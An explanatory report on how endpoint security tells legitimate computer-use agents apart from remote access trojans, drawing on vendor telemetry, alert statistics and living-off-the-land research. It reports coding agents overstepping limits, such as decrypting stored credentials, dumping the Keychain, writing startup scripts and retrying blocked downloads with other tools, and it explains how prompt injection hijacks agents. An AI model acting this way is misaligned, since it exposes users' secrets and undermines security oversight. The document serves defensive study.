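# Telling a legitimate computer-use agent apart from a remote access trojan

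## What are computer-use agents, remote access trojans and endpoint detection?

A computer-use agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions on a computer, such as commands, clicks or file edits, and receives their results. This includes coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A remote access trojan, or RAT, is malware that gives an outsider control of a computer without its owner's informed consent. Both run commands, read files and exchange data with another machine, and security software records much the same events for both. Companies that let staff use agents often run them on the same laptops they defend against trojans, so their security teams need to tell the two apart. They also need to notice when an approved agent is carrying out an outsider's instructions or has exceeded its own instructions.

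### Two loops

For detection purposes, *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, over the network or on the same machine, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell (the program that accepts typed commands), the file system or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a homemade script of a few dozen lines fit this definition.

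*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes a loop between an application and the model. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given pixel or typing text. The application carries out those calls on the computer and returns the results, and the model then either requests more actions or finishes with a written answer. Anthropic's toolset has 17 such tools, and developers typically add one for shell commands and one for editing files. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for its own models. In both designs, the model acts on the computer only through a local program, which fetches the next actions from elsewhere, performs them and sends back the results.

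A trojan works in much the same way. *To Catch a Ratter*, by Farinholt, Rezaeirad and colleagues, examines DarkComet, a widely used RAT with a stub on the victim's machine and a controller on the attacker's. Once the victim opens the stub, often an email attachment, it contacts the controller's address repeatedly until it connects. It then waits for commands and executes them, and the operator watches the results in a graphical window. The researchers ran 1,165 DarkComet samples on decoy computers in 2016 and recorded 785 sessions with live operators. Operators tried to watch through the webcam in 61% of cases and to listen through the microphone in 26%. Many also opened a remote desktop or took files and passwords.

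A person chooses a remote access trojan's next command, while a model chooses a computer-use agent's. This difference is unreliable because an attacker can also use a model to choose commands. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote administration tools from RATs by authorisation and intent. People use a remote administration tool with consent, while a RAT hides from the user. This is the right distinction, but a sensor can only record events on the computer, such as a program opening a shell, and not whether the owner understood and agreed.

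### Shared abilities

The overlap between agents and trojans is easiest to judge ability by ability, as in the table below. For trojans, the table uses *DarkComet* (2019) and *jRAT* (2018), two entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' software and techniques. jRAT runs on several operating systems. For agents, the table uses Anthropic's documentation and, in the rows on credentials and persistence, *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis by the security company Sophos of what coding agents did on its customers' Windows machines. Synthetic input means mouse and keyboard events that software generates, and persistence means arranging to start again after a reboot.

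| Ability | Computer-use agent | Remote access trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Runs commands through a shell tool | DarkComet opens a remote command shell |
| Files | Edits files through a text-editing tool | jRAT browses the file system; DarkComet loads new files onto the machine |
| Screen capture | Takes screenshots to choose its next action | jRAT takes screenshots |
| Synthetic input | Clicks, drags, scrolls and types | DarkComet takes over the mouse and keyboard |
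| Stored credentials | Some coding agents have decrypted browser data or listed the credentials that Windows stores | jRAT captures passwords saved in browsers |
| Persistence | Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder | DarkComet adds registry entries that launch it at every startup |
| Outbound connection | Sends results to a model provider, unless the model runs locally | DarkComet can reach its controller over ordinary web traffic; jRAT can reconnect at set intervals |

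The shell, file, screen and input rows describe what makers build a computer-use agent to handle, whereas the credential and startup rows describe what particular agents did on particular machines. DarkComet can also log keystrokes, record sound and video, and switch off the firewall and antivirus software, and it has installed itself under names such as WinDefender.exe. Nothing in Anthropic's toolset corresponds to these behaviours. They give a defender some evidence of a trojan, but their absence proves little because an attacker can control the computer without them.

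NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* defines a computer-use agent as one that acts with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025) found that other systems therefore cannot reliably distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A trojan that runs under the victim's account creates the same problem.

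### What endpoint detection records

An endpoint is a laptop, workstation or server on which people or programs work. Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, is security software that records activity there, raises alerts and can block actions. It usually has two parts, described in the *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* (2020) from NIAP, a US certification body. A "host agent" on each computer (the name has nothing to do with AI) collects data, and a central server analyses it. The server must collect at least the operating system's version, the machine's network address, logins, process starts, the code libraries that processes load, and the names of files that they create. The host agent also executes commands from a management server, so the defender's own tool takes commands over the network, as remote-administration software does.

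Telemetry is the stream of events that such tools record. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes one source, Sysmon, a monitoring component built into Windows. When a process starts, Sysmon records the full command line, cryptographic hashes that identify the program file, and the parent process (the one that started it). It also records file creation, changes to the Windows registry and domain name lookups. Sysmon can log network connections too, but Microsoft leaves that off by default because of the volume.

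Analysts join the parent entries into a process tree, the record of which program started which other program. Sophos published this one, from a machine where Claude Code was using an add-on for browser automation:

```
Claude Code
└─ bash
   └─ browse.exe
      └─ node.exe
         └─ powershell.exe
```

Claude Code opened a bash shell, which launched the add-on's browser program. That program started node.exe, which runs JavaScript, and node.exe called PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, which decrypted sensitive browser data. Sophos judged the episode almost certainly benign because the agent was automating a browser session, but a thief looking for saved logins would also want to decrypt that data.

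Trees like this show the order of events and the programs responsible, but not the reason for them. *ADR* (2026), which presents a detection system for agents in companies, points out that EDR records an agent writing a file but not the user's prompt behind it or the agent's reasoning about what to write. The tree can also miss actions. Canale and Soulis note that some agents edit files or make web requests inside their own process without starting a shell, so there is no child process to show in the tree.

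### Rules, baselines and error rates

According to Microsoft, no single Sysmon event indicates malicious activity by itself, so a detection system has to turn events into alarms. Noel, Wijesekera and Youman divide the general methods for doing this into misuse detection, which matches known patterns of intrusion, and anomaly detection, which searches for departures from normal behaviour.

In misuse detection, someone writes a fixed rule describing a pattern, and the software raises an alarm or blocks the action whenever that pattern appears. The PowerShell step in the tree above triggered such a rule, which Sophos wrote to catch processes decrypting browser credentials. A behavioural baseline is a model of normal activity, and the software flags whatever departs from it. As InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* notes, this approach depends entirely on the statistical definition of normal.

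If an accountant's laptop has never run PowerShell, a baseline for that laptop would flag the first use, even if it was innocent, while a baseline for a developer's laptop that runs PowerShell all day would not flag it. A rule against credential decryption would treat both laptops alike, and would miss any theft that used a method nobody had written a rule for. Attackers who use only tools already on the system, a practice known as living off the land, give such rules less to match. Agents pose a different problem for baselines because, as NVIDIA notes, the same request will probably produce a different sequence of actions each time.

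Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks.

Precision can be poor even when the true-positive and false-positive rates look good. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 agent sessions are attacks, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Accuracy would hide this problem, because even a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. In its guidance on these measures, Google advises against relying on accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

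### Prompt injection

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, documents, error messages and other people's code. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a lentil soup recipe on a page that ends with an instruction for AI assistants to finish with a rhyme about penguins. The injection works if the agent adds the rhyme to its summary.

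It can work because the model receives the user's request and the content of the page together, as input to the same decision. Jones and colleagues identify a lack of provenance tracking, meaning that the agents they examined did not properly track where each piece of input came from. They also point out that the text need not be in a file or a page's code. Many agents read the screen as an image, so words in a banner or a tooltip are enough.

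Developers have since added defences. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to resist injected instructions, and that classifiers scan screenshots and other tool results for them. When a classifier finds a likely injection, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images over the user's, and it tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

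Prompt injection is difficult for endpoint detection because it need not bring any new software onto the computer. The attacker's instructions arrive in text the agent reads, over a connection it had a legitimate reason to open, and the agent can carry them out with tools it already has permission to use.

### Four cases and three questions

A defender who finds an agent-like program running has to establish whether it is an agent, whether it is approved, and whether it is doing what it was authorised to do. The answers separate four cases.

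A legitimate computer-use agent is genuine, approved and working on its user's task. In practice, it is difficult to confirm all three without stopping useful work every time PowerShell appears in a process tree.

A hijacked agent is also genuine and approved, but it is carrying out an attacker's instructions. Checking the program's identity will not expose it, so an analyst has to check whether its actions fit its authority. *ADR* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a support ticket, after which the agent reads SSH keys (files that allow logins to other machines) and makes a web request. Reading keys may be proper in another task, so the analyst needs to know what the user asked for to tell that it is improper here.

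A misbehaving agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* cites an Anthropic review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three in which a model crossed from a test into real production systems. The question is again whether the agent is doing what it was authorised to do, but the remedy differs from that for a hijacking, where the defender looks for the planted text and whoever planted it. Long before these agents existed, NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) listed authorised users who misuse their privileges alongside malware and outside attackers as causes of incidents, and added that many incidents are not malicious.

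Malware can also pose as an agent or drive one. Sophos examined 38 cases of hostile activity involving AI, most of them from the year to June 2026, and in 30 the attackers were impersonating AI software. One of the files was a repackaged claude.exe that was really a malware loader, a program that starts other malware. The name of such a file doesn't help determine whether it is an agent at all.

Malware that uses a model while it runs is rarer. Sophos cites LAMEHUG, which generated its commands with a publicly available language model, but had not confirmed a case in its own telemetry. You et al. use the term "agentic RAT" for a trojan with a model inside its decision loop, and offer it as a working research definition, not an established category of malware. Such a program would meet all of Canale and Soulis' conditions for an agent, so a defender who establishes that a program is an agent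 still has to ask who approved it.

Lack of approval does not make a program malware, however. Canale and Soulis wrote their detector for agents that employees install without telling the IT department, usually to get their work done. Such an agent may be genuine and do exactly what the employee asked, even though the company that owns the computer never agreed to it.

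## What does endpoint detection report when a legitimate agent works?

Endpoint detection flags much of a legitimate agent's ordinary work as intruder activity. Agents decrypt saved browser data, download programs with obscure system tools and write scripts to the startup folder. Security companies wrote rules to detect these actions when almost all of them came from malware or human intruders.

### Which rules agents trigger

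The process tree in the previous section comes from a larger Sophos analysis of seven days of telemetry from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Sophos examined the detection rules that agents and their child processes had triggered. These included blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which record it but let it proceed. Sophos grouped the hits by MITRE ATT&CK tactic, which is the goal an attacker would have in taking the same action. It counted machines rather than events, so an agent that repeatedly retries a blocked command on one machine does not inflate the figures.

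Credential access accounted for 56.2% of hits on the blocking rules, and execution, which covers running code in ways that attackers favour, accounted for 28.8%. The third-largest group, at 4.1%, was agents trying to run programs with a poor Sophos reputation score. None of the programs Sophos examined in that group appeared malicious.

Hits on the silent rules were distributed differently, with 38.5% for evasion (hiding from security software) and 34.0% for command and control, the channel through which an attacker sends orders to a compromised computer. Sophos attributes the pattern to agents making network calls, starting child processes and writing command lines that resemble attackers' own. The command-and-control figure matters most for telling agents from trojans, because a trojan's operator needs that channel to do anything. A command-and-control alert, which ought to be strong evidence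 of a trojan, is much weaker evidence on a machine where a coding agent is running.

The examples show why credential access came first. The earlier process tree triggered the rule against decrypting browser credentials, which accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. The browser add-on in that tree belongs to GStack, a widely used pack of skills for coding agents. Its purpose was probably harmless, but Sophos wrote that the rule was right to fire because it is meant to block this behaviour.

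The activity on a second machine looked worse. Claude Code shut down the running browser processes one after another, then ran a Python script that opened the browsers' credential stores. Claude Code also listed the logins in Windows Credential Manager, which Sophos says would be enough by itself to get one of its analysts on a call. The script's name, decrypt_wp_pass.py, suggests that somebody wanted to recover a password, but not whose password or why. Claude Code was running with --dangerously-skip-permissions, a flag that turns off the prompts asking the user to approve each action, so the user may never have seen these steps.

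OpenAI's Codex produced the example that most resembles a person at a keyboard. It tried to download the official Python installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos' software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a different destination for the file, and several more times about ten minutes after that. Three seconds after the last failure, it switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that can download files, and a different rule blocked that too.

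The file was legitimate, but attackers often use both tools to bring in malware without arousing suspicion. An intruder whose first method fails will also try another. Analysts used to take such a switch as a sign of a live opponent rather than a fixed script, but Sophos now says harmless agents do it routinely.

Cursor's attempt to write to the Windows startup folder is harder to explain. The agent tried to use PowerShell to place a script there that would have run at every login, and Sophos blocked it. The file's name referred to an application called EZConvert, so the agent may have been setting up a program for its user, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm this. Sophos considers a write to that folder a warning sign unless it comes from a trusted installer, and would not expect one from a coding agent.

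Some detections come from a rule Sophos wrote more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell that used a particular way of formatting text as a mild disguise. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, apparently just out of habit, and Sophos has tightened the rule to reduce false positives.

All of these percentages are shares of rule hits, and Sophos does not give the totals behind them. They don't show how many agents were running, or how many worked all week without triggering a rule. The 56.2% means that when an agent tripped a blocking rule, the rule was usually about credentials, not that most agents go after credentials.

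The sample may also be small. The percentages that Sophos gives for its three largest groups of blocking hits match counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 after rounding, and those for its four credential-access rules match counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Sophos doesn't report these counts, and larger totals could produce the same percentages, but the possibility of a small sample is a reason not to conclude much from a difference like that between 56% and 45%.

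One week is also too short to show a trend, and Sophos calls the work a first pass that needs further monitoring. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a narrow view of one vendor's customers, not a census of the industry. The examples are more reliable than the percentages, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a legitimate agent can do these things.

### One session with two explanations

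Examining a whole session may not resolve the ambiguity of a single rule hit. Elastic, which also makes endpoint security software, reconstructed several days of activity on a developer's Mac in July 2026 and was left with two explanations that both fit.

The machine had shown unusual activity for days beforehand. On 20 July Elastic's software began flagging VPN programs as malicious, though Elastic says this label can be noise when the VPN is a commercial product. On 21 July a shell ran a Python script from a temporary folder, and the script connected to an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data rather than send it. The same day, an ordinary file utility touched the file where Claude Code keeps notes between sessions. The agent may have been updating its notes, but an attacker who wanted to influence later sessions would also have reason to write to that file. On 22 July the number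 of processes started by AI tools rose sharply.

The main events came on 23 July, in Claude Code sessions that included a flag for bypassing permission prompts. They depend on a kind of service called a tunnel. A laptop behind a firewall normally cannot accept visitors from the internet. A tunnel program gets around this by opening an outgoing connection to a provider, which assigns a public web address and passes anyone who visits it back down that connection. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished work to colleagues, and attackers use them to reach machines they could not otherwise reach. Elastic describes four things that happened under the agent:

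1. A shell requested the login page at a public tunnel address over and over until the page responded normally. It then submitted a username and password and retrieved a summary, from which it picked out a figure called "spend". The session made similar requests to an address at a second tunnel provider. The commands contained the password in readable form and printed status messages in Cyrillic script, including the word for "check".
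2. The session started cloudflared, a tunnel program from the internet company Cloudflare, to publish a service running on the laptop. Elastic had to reconstruct what the command probably looked like, because the telemetry did not include its arguments.
3. The session installed LaunchAgents, which are files that tell macOS to start a program automatically. Their names referred to a server, to several tunnels and to a "watchdog", which ran every 60 seconds. The session also checked that the public login page was still up.
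4. The session searched the list of running processes for related programs.

Two rules fired on connections to suspicious web destinations, one on persistence set up by an AI tool, and one on the process search. The software also flagged a second tunnel program, ngrok, as a malicious file. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so an analyst had to piece it together from separate alerts.

Elastic's two readings, set side by side, look like this:

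| Event | Harmless reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests, then a login | The agent is testing a dashboard that the developer has just put online | Someone is logging in to an exposed service, and the repeated requests are malware checking in with its controller |
| Tunnel to a local service | The developer wants to open the dashboard from elsewhere | An outsider gains a way past the firewall |
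| LaunchAgents and watchdog | The dashboard stays available after a restart | The outsider's access survives a restart |
| Search for processes | The agent is checking that its services are running | An intruder is looking for security software |

Some details favour a harmless explanation. One LaunchAgent had "lhr" in its name, which matches the domain of the first tunnel address, and the later checks went to a login page like the one the agent had already used. This makes sense if both addresses led back to one dashboard on this laptop and the agent was testing its own work. The Cyrillic messages could have come from a developer who writes in Russian as well as from a foreign attacker.

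Even if the dashboard was on the laptop, the request to put it online may have come from the developer or from a prompt injection. An injected prompt could have led the agent to open the same tunnel and install the same LaunchAgents, and the process tree would be identical. To decide between the two, an analyst would want to know what the user asked for, which program was answering on the local port, and who visited the public address. The agent's own records would contain the user's request, and the tunnel provider is better placed than a sensor on the laptop to know where visitors came from.

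Reputation data does not help much either. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security products, had flagged one tunnel provider's main domain. People abuse free tunnels, so it is reasonable to look closer after seeing the flag, but it reflects the provider's customers in general, not this particular one.

The analyst could also call the developer and ask. Fishbein (2026) points out in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* that when users knew nothing about suspicious activity on their machines, it used to be very likely that an attacker had taken over. Now an agent may have opened a tunnel while doing something the user asked for, so the user can honestly deny having opened it.

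Elastic also reviewed three shorter cases on other machines:

- Claude Code used Python and a scripting tool, both supplied with macOS, to write JavaScript into a temporary folder and run it repeatedly.
- A Cursor session tried to dump decrypted contents of the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and to filter them for access tokens to a project-management service and to the agent's external tools. Elastic's software blocked it.
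- Claude Code, with permission prompts bypassed, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It then tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, re-signed the program itself and tested a shell startup file that could be used for persistence.

On the first Mac, Elastic also recorded a command that read Claude Code's own access token from the Keychain and printed it. This is documented behaviour for Claude Code, though it looks alarming in an alert. The other Keychain command decrypted the whole store to search for other services' tokens, which exposes far more than reading one token does, whatever the agent was trying to do.

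### False alarms and risky acts

An alert about a legitimate agent may misreport what happened, or it may correctly report what happened even though no attacker was involved. People often call both kinds of alert false positives, but they need different responses.

Yang, Chen and colleagues made this distinction before coding agents were common, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They reserve "false positive" for harmless activity that a detector wrongly identifies as an attack. A "benign trigger" is a correctly matched event with a legitimate business explanation, such as a warning about an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. In their study of 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022, 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attack attempts and 0.01% were connected with successful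 attacks. They warn that these proportions may not hold for endpoint detection, though the definitions still apply there.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with security analysts, who commonly believed that benign triggers caused most of their so-called false positives. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* have a similar category, the "benign true positive", for suspicious activity that is authorised or otherwise not malicious. A Microsoft support answer gives the example of known activity by an approved application, which seems to fit a company's coding agent well.

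Fishbein's examples include two clear cases of the first kind, in which the alert was wrong about the facts. In one, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop set off ransomware alerts at several companies, although it was only unpacking and updating files as installers do. In the other, Codex started PowerShell, which found a free port on the same machine, launched a Python script from the project folder and saved its output to log files. This set off an alert for a possible reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider types commands on the victim's computer, but no outsider was involved.

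When GStack decrypted browser data, the alert correctly described a process decrypting browser credentials. If the company has approved this form of browser automation, the alert is a benign trigger.

Analysts can't safely ignore every "benign trigger", although the term implies that they can. One agent in Fishbein's data needed a single token and got it by writing every secret in the macOS Keychain to a temporary file. Nobody had attacked the machine, and the user may well have wanted the agent to fetch that token, but for a while any other program able to read the file could have taken all of the user's passwords. A code editor in the same data, apparently for innocent reasons, used its user's own account to open a public ngrok tunnel, which left a way into the machine from the internet.

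Some alerts are for risky acts by approved programs. Approving a program doesn't mean approving everything it does, and a user who asks for one token hasn't agreed to expose all the others. An analyst who closes such an alert as a false positive is right that there was no intruder but leaves the company exposed. The company may still need to delete a file, close a tunnel or change passwords, which it wouldn't need to do after a mistaken ransomware alert.

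Classifying a case as a risk or a real attack takes judgement. Fishbein describes an incident in which Cursor started PowerShell and used a Windows component to copy the memory of a running process, a well-known way to steal credentials. She thinks the agent was probably trying to debug something and calls the result a serious risk. Yet she includes the example in her section on real attacks, just after stating that none of the detected threats was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. By her definitions, the incident looks like a risk, because it involved an exposure but no confirmed compromise.

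### What the alert counts measure

Fishbein's larger contribution is a count of how often each kind of alert occurs. She works for Intezer, a security company, and reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, had to do with AI. She sorted those by the activity behind them:

| Category | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
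|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission safeguards off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

The 0.02% in the last row is not an estimate of how often attackers hijack agents, because "AI-related" is a broader category than "triggered by an agent". The attacks that Fishbein describes as real were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, such as a fake invitation to a Google Gemini advertising account. These emails had nothing to do with an agent running on a computer.

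Noise and risk also overlap. Fishbein counts agents running without permission prompts as the main risk, but also reports that these launches are the largest single source of false positives. One event can be both, because an alert can wrongly attribute a malware technique to Codex while Codex is running without safeguards. Whether a reviewer calls that event noise or a risk depends on whether they judge the alert or the state of the machine. Reclassifying a twentieth of the noise as risk would nearly double the number of risks, so the 5.8% depends heavily on how Intezer applied its definitions.

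The growth figure has similar problems. Fishbein reports a rise of 685% between February and June 2026, which means that June's figure was nearly eight times February's. She describes this in one place as a rise in AI-related alerts as a share of all alerts and in another as a rise in their number. Both can be true only if the total number of alerts stayed roughly level. She also mentions an 18-fold rise over six months, but the 685% figure is safer because she limits it to the months when reporting was stable across regions. However, Intezer was adding customers during the study, which alone would raise the number of alerts. A rise is easy to believe given how quickly companies have adopted agents, but its exact size may partly reflect Intezer's own growth.

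Intezer also has a commercial interest in the result. Its product page, *Strengthen your security posture with AI SOC*, advertises automated investigation of alerts, which is useful to companies that receive many mostly harmless ones. Fishbein advises companies not to plan for today's volume, saying they would run short of capacity within a quarter. This does not make the counts wrong, and a company trying to frighten its customers would probably not have led with 0.43%. But Intezer chose the sample and did the sorting itself, and it does not say how many customers the data cover.

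In her figures, automated triage judged 79.8% of the AI-related alerts benign, while Intezer classed 94.1% as noise after investigation. At least 14% of the alerts, or more than 10,000, were therefore harmless cases that triage had first called suspicious or malicious. Severity labels were no more reliable. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict, triggered by a developer's coding agent unpacking files to set up a working environment.

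The system closed 81.7% of the alerts without an analyst seeing them and passed 5.4% to a person. It closed slightly more alerts than it classified as benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of all alerts, around 1,400, without a benign verdict. Fishbein does not say what those were. They would be worth examining, because a system might flag a risky act by an approved program as suspicious and then dismiss the alert after identifying the agent.

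These alerts have a precision of 0.02%, or about 5.8% if exposures also count as worth reporting. Uber reports far better figures for its own agent-detection system, which *ADR* describes. Analysts there labelled 34% of the alerts they reviewed as true positives, 17% as true but not malicious and 49% as false.

Uber's and Intezer's numbers measure different things. Uber's system uses the agents' session records, including users' prompts, and its analysts saw only sessions that had already passed through automated screening. Their most common true positives were exposed credentials, many of which Intezer would presumably have classed as risk. The true but harmless alerts came mainly from Uber's own staff testing its defences, and the false ones came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as analysing a big codebase. Even with the prompts and the screening, about half of what reached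 Uber's analysts was a false alarm.

These counts all start from alerts, so they miss any attack that triggers no rule. Yang and colleagues could check for missed attacks because they had separate forensic reports on successful ones. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that fell within the period of their data. Intezer had no such independent record, so its finding that no customer's own agent had caused a compromise applies only to incidents that its customers' tools detected.

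## What does research on living-off-the-land attacks teach?

Security teams had trouble telling intruders from legitimate users of the same tools long before computer-use agents existed. Administrators maintain computers with PowerShell, certutil and dozens of other built-in programs, and attackers who live off the land use the same programs to steal passwords and move between machines. Agents now run many of these programs too, so research on these attacks is a good place to look for evidence that distinguishes legitimate use from an attack when both involve the same tools.

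### Why checks on files fail

A DarkComet operator has to get a new file onto the victim's computer. Security software can compare that file's hash with a list of known malware, check whether a recognised company signed it, or run it in isolation to see what it does.

Checking signatures, file hashes and malware lists doesn't help defenders detect misuse of ntdsutil, a Windows program for maintaining the database of user accounts. Microsoft signs it, its hash matches that of every other genuine copy, and it does no harm until somebody gives it a harmful command. A company that added it to a malware list would mainly block its own administrators from using it. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, a 2024 joint guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, warns that a valid signature or hash can mislead defenders into thinking that a tool is safe for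 every user.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned that attackers who use built-in tools can also avoid endpoint security products that raise an alert when a third-party application appears, and can leave less evidence in default logs.

A public catalogue called LOLBAS lists at least 347 Windows programs that attackers can misuse, according to Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues in *SENTINEL* (2026). Similar catalogues exist for Unix and macOS.

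### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. It has broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and US agencies believe it wants to be in a position to disrupt them during a conflict. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years and rarely used malware once inside. A typical intrusion goes like this:

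1. The group studies the target's network, staff and habits.
2. It exploits a flaw in a firewall, router or VPN device that faces the internet, then connects over the VPN as a remote employee would.
3. It obtains an administrator's password and uses it to log in to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins for a Windows network.
4. It searches event logs with PowerShell, concentrating on particular users and periods.
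5. It uses built-in backup and database tools to copy NTDS.dit, the file that holds the usernames and hashed passwords of everyone on the network.
6. It takes the copy away and tries to recover the passwords on its own machines.

From the third step to the fifth, the group can use only a real administrator's account and programs that come with Windows. Afterwards it does very little. In one compromise it probably copied the password file from three domain controllers over four years, presumably to keep its stolen passwords current. A detector triggered by bursts of unusual activity would have few opportunities to catch the group.

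The group also seems to know what defenders look for. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours, which would defeat an alert on late-night logins. It has also selectively deleted logs.

The group occasionally departed from its usual practice. CISA also found the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, an outdated Windows library in a folder where it didn't belong, and a proxy program under an innocuous name. File checks could have caught some of these, but a defender who relied on them could have detected the group only when it made such an exception.

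Network addresses were not much help either, because the group routed its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from the UK's cyber security agency and its partners, explains that fixed blocklists work less well against such networks because their devices keep changing. It suggests that companies learn which connections to their VPN are normal and ask whether they would expect any from consumer broadband, as a company whose staff work from home would.

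### What the official guidance recommends

The joint guide draws partly on the work of red teams, who attack a network with its owner's permission to test its defences. CISA's red teams often used publicly known living-off-the-land techniques, and defenders rarely detected them.

The guide's explanation is as much about organisations as about technology. Security staff often work apart from IT staff, so they don't know which administrative activity is normal. Makers of endpoint software may assume built-in tools are safe, or administrators may ask for exceptions so the software won't block their work. The red teams often found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs commands on other computers.

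Default logs leave out details that an analyst would need, and some vendors charge extra for better logs. Even good logs can contain too much, because vulnerability scanners and automated management accounts constantly perform privileged actions that look suspicious. A real attack is a small part of all this suspicious-looking activity. Coding agents have added to this existing problem.

The guide recommends logging full command lines and PowerShell activity, and sending the logs to a central store where an intruder can't alter them. If a group deletes logs, the separate store matters as much as the detail.

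The guide recommends keeping a baseline of which tools each administrator normally uses, with which commands, at what times and on which machines. The baseline should also include the order in which programs normally start. It should cover each built-in tool separately, because a company may use a tool regularly but always with the same arguments or under the same account. The use of automated tools should be "predictably bounded" by time of day, by the machines involved and by the accounts they can affect.

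The guide also recommends choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging them heavily, and blocking or raising an alert on all others. This is partly to make detection easier. If nobody is allowed to run ntdsutil on an office laptop, a single attempt is worth investigating, and the analyst doesn't need a statistical model to spot it. Companies can also set lists of permitted programs by job.

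All of this is sensible, but it is based on experience from incidents and exercises, not on measured detection rates, and the agencies say none of it is foolproof.

Later guidance has added to the guide without replacing it. The copy on an Australian government site still lists its last update as 8 February 2024. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which agencies from several countries published in August 2024, repeats the advice on baselines. It also warns that default log retention periods are often too short, since companies can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Even 18 months of logs would not have covered the start of Volt Typhoon's longest intrusions.

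The same document is more optimistic about detection. Using Volt Typhoon as a case study, it argues that the group's behaviour would look abnormal compared with ordinary business activity. That is easy to accept for copying the password database, which few people ever do, but harder to accept for a PowerShell query. The document also lists anomalies, such as unusual script execution or an account using services it doesn't normally use, and notes that any of them could be legitimate.

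### Testing detectors on matched commands

Shoeb and colleagues tested how well software can distinguish harmless from malicious uses of the same tools. They collected 7,049 Windows commands, 6,613 harmless and 436 malicious. The harmless commands came from the logs of 50 company workstations, administrators' scripts on GitHub and automated system tasks. The malicious ones came from documented campaigns by hacking groups, red-team exercises and examples of LOLBAS abuse. The researchers trained their models on 70% of the commands and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

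They then built a harder test by pairing 50 Volt Typhoon commands from Microsoft and CISA reports with 50 harmless commands from company logs, matched by tool and number of arguments. They kept all the Volt Typhoon commands out of the training data.

The table compares three of the models. TF-IDF is a simple method that weights the words in a command by how distinctive they are, BERT is an older language model that interprets words in context, and SENTINEL is the researchers' own detector. The paper reports the attacks each model caught. The errors on harmless commands for TF-IDF and BERT are calculated from their overall accuracies of 70% and 74%.

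| Model | Accuracy on validation data | Volt Typhoon commands caught | Matched administrative commands misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 98.72% | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| BERT | 99.29% | 29 of 50 (58%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| SENTINEL | 99.43% | 47 of 50 (94%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

SENTINEL combines four components. The first is BERT. The second reads commands character by character to handle disguised spellings. The third compares up to five commands from the same hour, and the fourth flags commands unlike the harmless ones in its training data. Removing the character component lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, the largest drop among the components the researchers tried removing.

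SENTINEL improved only the detection of attacks. It misjudged as many administrative commands as the simplest method in the table, and its 10% false-positive rate is high for tools that are mostly used legitimately.

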